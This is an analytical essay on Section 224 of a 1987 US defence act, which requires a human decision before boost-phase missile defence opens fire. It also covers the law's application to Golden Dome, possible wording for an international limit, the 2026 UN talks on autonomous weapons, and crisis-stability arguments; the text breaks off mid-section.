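An agency must not "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of a forbidden system. Most weapons rules apply when someone uses or deploys a weapon, but an agency can break this one years earlier, for example by writing a requirement for software that opens fire by itself.

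However, the sentence does not mention deployment or use. Section 226 of the same 1987 act required a new law for deployment, but Congress repealed it in 1996 (U.S. Code, 2017), which left a gap. A commander who improvised an automatic mode on an existing system might not break Section 224, because nobody would have developed anything.

Whether the rule forbids a system depends on what the system "would permit". Read strictly, this rules out an automatic firing mode even if commanders promise never to switch it on. The distinction between having such a mode and using it matters because adding one can be a small software change, and Patriot and Aegis already have one.

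"Command and control systems" probably meant a particular part of SDI. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), published four months after the act, treats battle management and command, control and communications as a programme separate from sensors and weapons. Brilliant Pebbles would have made this separation less clear, because each interceptor's own computer would have managed its part of the battle. The better reading is that the rule covers that computer, since an agency could otherwise avoid the rule by moving the software from the ground into orbit.

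Section 224 does not define "strategic defense" or "boost or post-boost phase". Strategic defence ordinarily means defence against long-range missiles aimed at the homeland, so the rule probably does not cover a shot at a short-range missile over a battlefield. GMD falls outside the rule because it attacks in midcourse, and cruise missile defences fall outside because the section covers only ballistic missiles. It is less clear whether the rule covers an interceptor that hits a missile while the bus is still releasing warheads, because some definitions put that shot in midcourse, where Section 224 does not apply.

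The hardest phrase to interpret is "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire", because directing fire can mean aiming it or ordering it. If it means aiming, software that assigns an interceptor to a missile has begun to direct fire, and a person must decide first. If it means ordering, software may assign targets without a person's decision as long as no interceptor leaves its satellite. The words "initiate" and "fire" favour the second meaning, because an assignment damages nothing until someone acts on it. Section 224 therefore most likely allows automated target assignment, which a phase limit would forbid.

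The phrase also leaves unclear whether one design would be allowed. A defence could launch an interceptor automatically and steer it to miss unless a person confirmed the attack during the flight, so waiting for the decision would not reduce the interceptor's reach. A lawyer for the programme could argue that an interceptor set to miss is not yet lethal fire. An opponent could answer that the defence starts directing lethal fire when it launches the interceptor.

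An "affirmative human decision" has to be a positive act, so a system that fires unless an operator stops it would break the rule, except if the earlier order to switch it on counts as the decision. The law sets no standard for what the person must know or how long they must think, so a crew member who presses a key three seconds after an alarm has made an affirmative decision.

Congress also left the executive branch to decide what counts as an "appropriate level of authority". The section does not mention the president or any rank, and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons uses a similarly open phrase. Boost-phase defence would push the decision down the chain of command, because whoever decides must already be at a console when the alarm sounds. A president who had to be woken and briefed could not decide in time.

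Section 224 carries no penalty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could find that an agency had paid for forbidden work, and Congress could then cut the programme's budget. A lawsuit would probably fail, since federal courts hear cases only from people who can show that they were harmed themselves. A president might object that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight. That objection is fairly weak, because the rule limits what agencies may develop and pay for, and Congress controls federal spending.

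### How many shots one decision may cover

The section requires a human decision but does not specify whether a person must decide for each missile, for each attack or once in advance. The answer determines which designs are legal.

| Design | If the law requires a decision for each target | If it requires a decision for each attack | If a decision in advance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes each pairing and a person approves it | Legal | Legal | Legal |
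| Software proposes a plan for a salvo and a person approves the whole plan | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| A person switches on automatic fire for a period, before any launch | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Software switches on automatic fire with no standing order from a person | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Software chooses the pairings in all four designs. A phase limit would forbid all four during the boost phase, unless its drafters treated a proposed pairing only as advice.

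The wording gives little support for reading the rule as requiring a human decision for each target. Congress could have written "each missile" or "each engagement", and a person "initiates" a battle only once. That reading would also have made the law nearly impossible to obey during the attack SDI was meant to stop, in which hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles might have launched within minutes. If Congress had wanted to end boost-phase research, it could have cut off the money directly.

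If a decision in advance is enough, the rule forbids almost nothing, because a person switches on every automatic weapon and that would count as an affirmative human decision. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a law without effect. Supporters of this reading could reply that the rule would still forbid software that arms itself, and that this was what worried the senators of 1984.

The most natural reading is the one in between, in which a person decides to open fire on the evidence of a particular attack and software then handles the individual shots. Brilliant Pebbles is some evidence for this reading. The SDI office developed the interceptors with money from Congress for several years after the act passed, even though each would have chosen its own target. The design included a link for instructions from commanders on the ground, so a human order to begin could have satisfied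 the law. The programme does not show that a standing order given in peacetime would also have been enough.

Even this reading leaves the line between deciding on an attack and deciding in advance unclear. If one approval also covers missiles that launch later in the salvo, the only difference is whether the first missile has already launched.

### Whether the rule is still in force

Section 224 appears to still be law. Congress gave it no expiry date, unlike some other provisions of the same act. The restriction on antisatellite tests ended on 1 October 1988, and federal money for an SDI research centre was to stop five years after the centre's first contract. Section 224's operative sentence refers to strategic defence in general. Its heading refers to "SDI architecture", and SDI no longer exists under that name, but a heading does not normally narrow the text below it.

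Between the 2017 and 2021 editions of the U.S. Code, the official arrangement of federal law by subject, the editors replaced the full text of the rule with a summary in the past tense. In the summary, a note under a section about weapons budgets, the rule "prohibited" the government from supporting such systems, which may give readers the impression that it has lapsed. The change has no legal effect, because editors cannot repeal a law. They made the same change to Section 223, the limit on technology transfers. A government compilation of the 1987 act dated February 2025 still prints both sections in full and marks the neighbouring Section 222 as repealed.

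The largest recent change to US missile defence law came in December 2024, when Congress moved much of it into a new group of sections beginning at 5501. The same act repealed many of the old notes, some because their content had moved and others because they were obsolete. The U.S. Code lists the repealing provision for each of these notes, but lists none for Section 224.

The fiscal 2026 defence act, Public Law 119-60, became law on 18 December 2025. It repealed at least one more note in the same part of the U.S. Code, a 1984 provision on managing technical data. A version of the Code updated after that act still lists Section 224 without marking it as repealed. Congress will have its next regular opportunity to change or remove the rule in the fiscal 2027 defence act.

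At least three other missile defence provisions have been called Section 224, so a search for "Section 224 repealed" can turn up the repeal of a different provision. Congress has repealed all three. It repealed a 1989 annual reporting requirement in 1999. The 2024 law repealed a 2002 provision on flight test results and Section 224 of Title 10, which was part of the U.S. Code chapter on defence budget matters.

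A new law can also override an old one without mentioning it, but courts seldom find that it has if agencies can obey both. In 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop, if money was available, a layer of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase. The plan was to include a test bed for fire control that would model an engagement from detection to intercept. The law did not require the interceptors to fire without a human order, so the agency could have obeyed both it and Section 224.

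The January 2025 executive order that created Golden Dome could not repeal the 1987 rule, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress then gave the programme a statutory basis. According to Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch*, the compromise text of the fiscal 2026 act added "a next-generation missile defense shield" to the national missile defence policy. A shield that requires a person to decide when to fire would also satisfy that policy.

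### Golden Dome under the rule

The federal government is already funding the kind of defence that Section 224 covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*, the 2025 budget law provided $24.4 billion, which President Trump called a down payment, for efforts related to Golden Dome, including $5.6 billion to develop space-based and boost-phase interceptors. The Space Force has since awarded contracts for prototype space-based interceptors.

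These contracts do not in themselves break Section 224. An interceptor's rocket, fuel tanks and heat-seeking sensor are not command and control systems, and the law allows boost-phase weapons that wait for a human order. A contract might break the law if it also covers software that decides when to fire, whether that software runs at a command post or on the satellite.

The programme also tested its command-and-control software in 2026. These tests matter under Section 224 because the ban covers support for development. If the tested software had a mode that could open boost-phase fire with no human decision, the agencies paying for it would already have a legal problem, years before any interceptor was on duty. They would not have that problem if the software only combined sensor data and recommended pairings.

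General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that people would have full control in peacetime and that the system would rely more on automation as a threat accelerated. Full human control in peacetime fits any reading of Section 224, but relying more on automation in wartime could mean several things.

The plan could have software take over tracking, sorting and target assignment as the number of missiles rises, while an officer still gives the order to open fire against each attack. That complies with the law on its most natural reading. The plan could instead let an officer who sees a crisis developing put the system into a mode in which it fires at any missile that meets set criteria. This complies only if a decision made before the attack is enough. If the system measures how fast the threat is growing and increases its own authority in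 response, no person has made the decision, and the plan breaks the rule on every reading.

Officials could settle much of this by explaining who orders the change to greater automation, whether that order can come before any missile has launched, and whether the software has a mode that fires without a further order. Guetlein's description is consistent with either a lawful or an unlawful arrangement on each point.

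Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, went further in 2025 by arguing for fully autonomous battle management. Section 224 would probably allow a system that tracked missiles, assigned interceptors and guided them without human help, provided it waited for one human order to begin. But if "fully autonomous" includes the decision to open fire during the boost phase, Congress would have to amend the law before any agency could lawfully plan for the system.

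The loosest reading is attractive because time is short and an order given the day before uses up no flight time. Programme lawyers will therefore be under pressure to accept a standing order as enough. They would have a respectable argument, but this reading weakens the 1987 rule the most.

### Section 1654 and who makes the decision

Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 defence act added a second rule, which makes engagement decisions in missile defence an inherently governmental function. People may mistake it for a stronger version of Section 224, but the phrase comes from federal contracting law, where it means work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. Agencies may hire companies to cook meals or write software, but not to command troops.

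Section 1654 therefore concerns who makes the decision, while Section 224 concerns whether a person makes it at all. If a contractor's employee personally approved every interceptor, that would meet even the strictest reading of Section 224's human decision requirement, provided the employee counted as an appropriate authority, but it would break Section 1654. If an Air Force colonel switched the system to automatic fire two days before it shot at a missile, the decision would still be the government's, so Section 1654 would probably not prevent it. Section 224 would, unless a decision made in advance is enough.

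Section 1654 could also be read as banning fully autonomous engagements in any phase of flight it covers, on the argument that a function reserved for federal employees cannot be left to software. But agencies automate a great deal of government work, such as calculating tax penalties, and the results still count as the agency's own decisions because officials adopted the rules behind them. The Pentagon could say the same about firing criteria that its officers had approved. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not require a separate decision for each target, since one officer's order could cover a salvo.

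The rule may have more effect on how the government buys software. A program that fires automatically needs a threshold above which it treats a plume as an attack, and a value for each place it defends. If a company's engineers choose those numbers and no officer reviews them, the company has made part of the engagement decision in advance, even if a soldier is on duty when the interceptor launches.

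## How an international limit could be worded

Section 224 binds only American agencies, and Congress can repeal it. An international phase limit would bind several governments, and their lawyers and engineers would have to agree on what its text allows their software to do in the first minutes of a missile's flight.

The closest international text comes from UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a person. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that such a weapon handles by itself. The draft contains no limit based on a missile's phase of flight.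 Such a limit would be similar to the limits on duration and area, but defined by the stage of the missile's flight.

The sample clauses below show how the wording of a limit changes what a defence may do. They do not come from a treaty or a government's proposal. In each one, "the line" is the point in the attacking missile's flight after which software may assign interceptors freely.

### Which act to restrict

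A clause on target assignment could read: *No automated system shall choose which interceptor is to attack which ballistic missile before the missile passes the line.* This is stricter than Section 224, which most likely allows software to pair interceptors with missiles as long as a person decides to fire.

This clause is weak because an interceptor can leave without a target. A commander could send a group of interceptors toward the area where missiles are rising, and software could pair them with missiles after the line. In the earlier example of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, interceptors that left after 45 seconds at 4 km a second would be 540 km closer by burnout. The software could also work out the pairings early and store them, and nobody outside the control room would know.

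Software could also suggest each pairing and leave an operator to press a key. The government could then argue that the operator made the choice. A stricter clause would rule this out: *No automated system shall choose, rank or recommend pairings of interceptors and missiles before the line.* But a crew pairing ten interceptors with ten missiles without software would often choose badly, so a government that wants to stop salvoes in the boost phase would refuse this wording. The clause also leaves a gap, because a screen that shows only the interceptors able to reach a missile, with the nearest one in red, is in effect a recommendation, even if it is not labelled as one.

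A clause on weapons release would be the easiest to accept: *No interceptor shall be launched at a ballistic missile before the line unless a person has decided to launch it.* The clause is close to Section 224 and allows software to assign targets from the first second, so it is not strictly a phase limit.

The word "launched" makes the clause hard to apply to interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in a silo has an obvious moment of launch, but one in orbit is already flying. If the satellite is itself the interceptor, it begins an attack by firing its engine, which satellites do routinely to adjust their orbits. The clause would have to cover any manoeuvre meant to bring the interceptor into a missile's path, and an outside observer could recognise such a manoeuvre only from where the interceptor went.

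A text that restricted both assignment and launch would prevent defenders from launching interceptors first and assigning their targets later. It would still have to state whether software may propose a plan for a person to accept. If so, the limit would mainly guarantee that a person sees each plan before launch, and it would add the decision time calculated earlier. Forbidding such proposals would come close to banning boost-phase defence against more than a few missiles.

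### What the person must do

If people may still assign or fire before the line, the text has to say what human act is enough. The strictest version is: *A person shall approve each pairing of an interceptor with a missile.* An operator could meet this rule by tapping through a list without reading it, so drafters might add a minimum time for each approval. With one operator, a five-second minimum would delay the response to the last of ten missiles by 50 seconds. In the illustrative time budget, covering that missile would then take about two and a half times as many interceptors as it would without the delay.

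A looser version is: *A person shall approve the response to each attack before any interceptor is launched.* The word "attack" is the weak point, because if a crew approves a response to the first three missiles of a salvo, its software may apply that approval to thirty.

Delegates in Geneva argued over nearly the same question in 2026. Their draft definition excluded weapons that attack only a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. According to an automatic transcript of the last session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Bangladesh objected that this could let a machine pick individual targets within a broad category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean a person had determined every member of the group. Panama and Colombia also supported that word order, which the Red Cross had suggested.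 South Korea and Spain thought a second "specific" added little.

Ireland objected more generally that the draft exclusion did not account for how an operator's original judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This objection is especially strong for a standing order in missile defence, which might remain in effect for days.

The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept the phrase "specific group of targets" but explained its meaning for the record, according to a second United Nations transcript. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category within which the system picks its own targets does not count as a specific group.

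Ten missiles that sensors are already tracking resemble a particular formation, while "any missile that rises from North Korea in the next hour" is a category. Drafters could use this distinction in a clause on salvoes: *An approval covers only missiles that the defence is tracking when the person gives it.* The crew would then have to approve again whenever more missiles appeared. The clause should also state whether an approval carries over when a missile releases its warheads.

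The loosest version requires approval only of a mode: *A person shall authorise automatic engagement in advance, for a stated area and period.* Commanders could make the authorisation permanent in practice by renewing it every morning. A cap on the length of the period, or a rule that the period may begin only after sensors have detected a launch, would prevent this. Under the second rule, approving a mode would be almost the same as approving a salvo.

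A treaty that required only "human control" would leave open whether a person could authorise automated target assignment in advance. Türkiye stated on record in Geneva that it did not read the experts' text as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Under a similar reading of a missile defence treaty, an order given the day before would meet the requirement.

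### Where to draw the line

Three kinds of missile show how the possible limits would work. The ICBM in the table below burns for 180 seconds and then releases warheads for another 500, much as the MX would have. The hypersonic glide vehicle is unpowered. A rocket accelerates it to several kilometres a second, and it then glides through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Russia and China have deployed such weapons. The short-range missile has a range of 300 km. It burns for about a minute, stays within the atmosphere with a peak altitude of roughly 75 km, and lands four or five minutes after launch.

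| The line | ICBM with several warheads | Glide vehicle | Short-range missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 180 seconds, with warhead paths still open to change | When the rocket stops, with the destination still open | About 60 seconds |
| End of warhead release | 680 seconds | Soon after burnout, when the glider separates | Soon after burnout, or never if the warhead stays attached |
| Impact point known to within 50 km | For each warhead, soon after its release | Only near the end of the flight | Soon after burnout, unless the missile manoeuvres |
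| 300 seconds after launch | Partway through warhead release | Early in the glide | Never, because the missile has landed |

A burnout clause could read: *before the last stage of the missile's booster has stopped burning.* Burnout is the easiest event to observe. But a defence facing an unfamiliar missile cannot tell that a stage is the last until no other stage ignites. Its software might treat the pause between two stages as burnout and assign interceptors early. The clause also does not cover the post-boost phase, unless the small engines on the bus count as a stage.

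If the limit used the natural line described earlier, the end of the post-boost phase, it would bar software from assigning interceptors *before the missile has released all its warheads and decoys.* The attacker would then control when the limit ended. A bus that released one cheap balloon every minute would keep the defence's software locked out for most of the flight, although people could still assign interceptors. The defender would be tempted to declare the release over too early, since only it sees its radar returns.

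A clause could refer to the impact point, with wording such as *before the defence can predict the missile's point of impact to within 50 km*. This wording is attractive because it depends on what the defence knows. Near the end of a long-range missile's burn, the impact point moves by about 180 km every second, so a defence could not meet this test until the last third of a second of the burn. In practice, it would meet the test at burnout or soon after.

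The impact-point test works poorly for glide vehicles because they can turn. A vehicle that accelerates sideways at 0.2 g for 100 seconds and then flies straight for another 500 seconds lands about 110 km to one side of its original course. The test would therefore bar automated assignment for almost the whole glide. It would also reward secrecy, because a government could claim any accuracy for sensors that nobody else may inspect.

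The simplest wording is a fixed time, such as "during the first 300 seconds after launch." Every party can count seconds, but missiles burn for different lengths of time. A limit of 180 seconds would cover the whole burn of a Hwasong-18 but would allow software to attack a Hwasong-15 during the last 109 seconds of its burn. A limit of 300 seconds would cover both burns, but also the entire flight of a missile with a 300 km range. If the treaty included battlefield defences, Patriot crews could never use automatic assignment against such a missile.

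The most workable end point for the limit is probably a fixed interval after burnout, with wording such as *until 600 seconds after the missile's booster has stopped burning*. Sensors can see burnout, the attacker cannot extend the interval with decoy balloons, and a missile like the MX would finish releasing its warheads within it. For glide vehicles, the interval would cover a long stretch of the glide, when defenders may have little time. Drafters could end the limit at burnout for glide vehicles, but only if the defence could then tell them apart from ballistic warheads.

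A government could also argue that the phrase "ballistic missile" in a treaty excludes glide vehicles, because they do not follow a ballistic path. While the booster is burning, the defence may not know whether the rocket carries a warhead or a glider. A government could then say that its software had mistaken an ICBM for a glider and was therefore allowed to assign interceptors. Defining the target by its rocket booster, whatever it carries, would prevent both arguments.

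### Which systems to cover

A treaty could restrict only strategic defence: *This article applies to defence against missiles with a range of more than 5,500 km.* This is the usual threshold for an ICBM, and it would exclude defences against shorter-range missiles. However, a missile's range is not apparent early in its burn, and some interceptors, such as those used by Aegis, work against both classes. American and Russian negotiators had the same difficulty in the 1990s when deciding which defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered. A government could label a boost-phase weapon a theatre defence, meaning one for a particular region or battlefield, and keep its software outside the limit.

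Covering theatre defence as well would remove that excuse, but it would meet strong resistance. States that face frequent short-range missile attacks depend on fast automated defences, because they have a few minutes' warning at most. A general limit at burnout would hardly affect them, since Patriot engages missiles late in flight, but a limit of several minutes would cover most or all of a short-range missile's flight.

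A narrower choice is to restrict weapons by where they are based: *This article applies to interceptors based in orbit.* Satellites are easier to count than software modes, and the clause would cover the part of Golden Dome that most needs automatic assignment. It would also have little effect on defence against short-range missiles. If such a missile burns for 60 seconds and the defence needs 45 to track it, an orbiting interceptor moving at 4 km a second has 15 seconds left and can cover only 60 km, so it would seldom get a shot. An orbiting interceptor could attack a glide vehicle's booster much as it would an ICBM, and the clause would cover that use too.

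A clause that covers only weapons in orbit would leave out ships, drones and ground launchers near a border, which can also attack a boosting missile and need fast decisions for the same reason. A state barred from automatic fire from orbit could move the same software to drones. To prevent that, the clause could apply to any weapon, including lasers, that attacks a missile before burnout, wherever the weapon is based.

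### How existing American texts treat defence

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode are the obvious examples.

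The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill known as the HALO bill, would put much of the directive's structure into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

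The HALO bill's list of exempted defences closely follows the directive's, but the bill exempts them only from the advance reviews. An exempt system would still need a named commander who answers for each engagement or class of engagements, limits on time, area and targets, and records detailed enough to check the engagement afterwards. The exemption does not apply if the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The military would then have to show that the system can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

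Boost-phase interceptors in orbit would probably not qualify for the exemption, because defending a whole country is hard to describe as "local defense". But the bill extends the exemption to networked weapons located away from the base they protect, so a government lawyer could argue that an interceptor over the Pacific is defending a particular crewed base in Alaska. The directive's wording allows the same argument.

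Another clause matters more for weapons in orbit. It bars an unmanned platform that has lost communications from choosing and attacking targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The operator may select "general classes" or types of target beforehand, however, so an interceptor that lost contact could still attack North Korean ICBMs on its own if its operator had selected them earlier. Selecting a class of target in this way amounts to approving a mode.

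The U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human intervention. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 uses *and* instead of *or*. Software that pairs interceptors with missiles and then waits for a person to fire therefore falls outside the UN definition but arguably inside the bill's. However, the bill also lists ranking targets and advising on when to fire among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so it regulates automated assignment without forbidding it in any phase of flight.

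In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission, with notice to Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The group chose five seconds because people need about three to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. Part of the evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, a very different task from missile warning. The group's paper also gives a reason to doubt the figure. It describes a Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds before its battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it concludes that manual and automatic modes hardly differ with so little time. The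 group accepts that five seconds is the bottom of the workable range and does not guarantee a good decision.

In the illustrative boost-phase budget, a single five-second decision would require only about 8% more interceptors. The proposal would probably not apply to boost-phase defence anyway, since there is a strong case that such a system is time-critical. A lawyer could also argue that hitting an unmanned missile is not a lethal engagement.

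The directive and the bill relax their reviews when an attack is sudden, and the five-second rule would exempt defences that cannot wait. A phase limit would do the reverse and apply where time is shortest, so its supporters cannot simply rely on the usual exemption for defence. They would have to argue that shooting a missile near the ship it is about to hit differs from shooting at a rocket over another country, before anyone is sure where it is going. The words "local defense" in the directive and the bill begin to draw that distinction.

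### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva experts have long disagreed about whether their text should cover defensive weapons. In a May 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch listed whether to include existing defensive systems among the controversial points of the definition. The December 2025 draft postponed the question by leaving room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

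By September 2026 the definition seemed likely to include missile defences. Before the experts adopted their report, in den Bosch recorded that the definition depended on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. On that understanding, a Patriot battery with an automatic mode meets the definition even though its job is defence, and so would an orbiting interceptor that can fire by itself. The words "would permit" in Section 224 also make capability the test.

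The word "lethal" could still exclude missile interceptors from the definition. South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the definition's main sentence, and Ireland and Panama opposed changes of that kind. Under the December draft, a weapon would not be excluded merely because it can be used to destroy objects without killing anyone. An interceptor built only to hit unmanned missiles is a harder case, since it may have no lethal use in the ordinary sense.

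The experts' text would ban only those weapons within its definition that cannot comply with the laws of war, and would regulate the others through human judgement and control. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) goes further. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature. A nuclear missile in flight is clearly such an object, so even these stricter rules would leave room for automated missile defence.

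The text became weaker during the last week. On 3 September in den Bosch removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. A further United Nations transcript records that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations, and Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

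The UN text no longer covers design and development, so drafters who wanted it to include a phase limit would have to put development back in. Section 224 applies from the planning stage, but a rule on use alone would first apply to boost-phase defence during a missile attack, when it would be too late to correct a breach.

The largest military powers took different positions. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later in September, gives Russia's fuller argument. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm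 in war, and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control. China's statement was short and more open. It supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not commit China to a binding treaty.

Russia's position is hard to reconcile with any of the sample clauses above, because each prescribes a form of human control. The American position is less clear-cut. The United States already has a law that requires a human decision in the boost phase, so it could offer other countries a rule close to Section 224 without giving up anything its agencies may lawfully build. A full limit on automated assignment would restrict Golden Dome more than American law does.

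By then, most of the convention's members supported negotiating a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them voting members. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged governments in August to allow only changes that strengthened the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues and that the experts' report should become the basis for negotiating a protocol, an addition to the convention that binds the states that join it.

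The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block it. Several formal meetings earlier in the week were also cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

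The states reached a compromise early on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to a resolution approved in October by a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

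A government could propose a phase limit to the experts during those two years. The limit would fit beside the draft's existing limits on duration and area, and the definition agreed in September probably covers the software. But the United States could block the proposal alone, and it is developing the interceptors that the limit would mainly restrict. Russia, which objects to any new restrictions, could also block it alone. A separate agreement among the few states with long-range missiles and defences against them would not need the consent of 128 governments, but it would still need American consent. The sample clauses also show how much the parties would have to settle before they knew what they were signing.

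## Strategic arguments for and against the limit

Governments would take on that drafting work only if they expected a phase limit to make nuclear war less likely, with drawbacks they could accept. Much of the dispute is about crisis stability, which means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Supporters of a limit think automated fire in the first minutes of a missile's flight would weaken crisis stability, while opponents think a slower defence would. Most published arguments are about missile defence or autonomous weapons in general, so some apply better than others to a rule about software in one part of a missile's flight.

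### Satellite launches and missile tests

A boost-phase defence has to fire before a rocket's destination is settled, so it could mistake a satellite launcher or a test missile for an attack. Supporters of a limit conclude that an automated defence will eventually destroy a rocket that threatened nobody, and that the country that launched it may see this as the start of a war.

The chance of mistakenly intercepting a space launch depends on the number of launches and the software's error rate. China and Russia together made more than 80 orbital launches in 2024, so 100 a year is a reasonable round figure. If the software wrongly took one launch in 10,000 for an attack, the chance of a mistaken interception would be 1% a year and nearly 10% over ten years. If commanders switched on the automatic mode for only ten days a year, the ten-year chance would fall to about 0.3%.

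That lower figure assumes the software is as accurate in a crisis as on an ordinary day, which is doubtful. A government in a crisis might stop announcing its launches or hurry replacement satellites into orbit from mobile launchers. If the error rate during those ten days rose to one in 100, the chance of a mistake over ten years would be about 24%.

Advance notice of missile launches would help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In August 2026, 41 states led by the United States called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches. China dismissed the call as political theatre and Russia asked for a detailed explanation, according to RuNews24.ru's *«Политический спектакль»* (2026).

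Requiring a person's approval would reduce the risk of hitting a harmless rocket but not remove it. Software can read a launch notice as well as a person can, and neither software nor a crew with 30 seconds to decide knows the rocket's destination. The crew's advantage is wider knowledge, for example that the two governments were talking that morning or that the rocket left a pad used only for satellites. Engineers can write some of this into the firing criteria beforehand, but not all of it. Only a ban on firing before burnout would remove the risk, and it would end boost-phase defence.

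### False alarms and the people who caught them

Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and people have recognised the mistakes. Supporters of a limit conclude that a person should assess a warning before any weapon, including an interceptor, is fired in response.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched an ICBM, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the satellites were new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

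On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Within minutes, the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

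An automated boost-phase defence would probably have fired in both 1983 and 1995. Its interceptors would have had a real rocket to hit in 1995 but no target in 1983, when the danger would have come from how Washington interpreted weapons manoeuvring over American territory.

These cases support a long pause better than a short one, because the people involved had minutes to decide. Ground radars detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon, so Petrov could have learned nothing from their lack of detections in the first 30 seconds. He could see at once that the warning showed only five missiles, which suggested a false alarm, but the same clue would mislead a crew watching North Korea, where a real attack might consist of five missiles.

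The record is also selective, because the known false alarms are the ones somebody caught, and one that nobody caught might have started a nuclear war. Air defence crews have a worse record. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. The Iranian general responsible said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Because the operator made the decision, the shot would have complied with a rule requiring a human to decide.

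### Two automated systems facing each other

If both sides automate, each side's software can respond to the other's within seconds, while leaders need minutes to learn what is happening. A small incident could then grow into a battle before either government had decided anything.

Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices, already falling that day, down by a further 5% or 6% within minutes. Prices began to recover after the exchange that handled the main futures contract paused trading for five seconds. Supporters of a phase limit could point to that pause as a model, since it stopped the programs from reacting to each other.

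Suppose American interceptors attack a Russian test missile. Russian sensors detect satellites firing their engines over Russia, and an automated Russian system attacks the satellites nearby. American rules treat an attack on the constellation as preparation for a nuclear strike, so the American software begins firing at every rising rocket. Each of these steps could take less than a minute.

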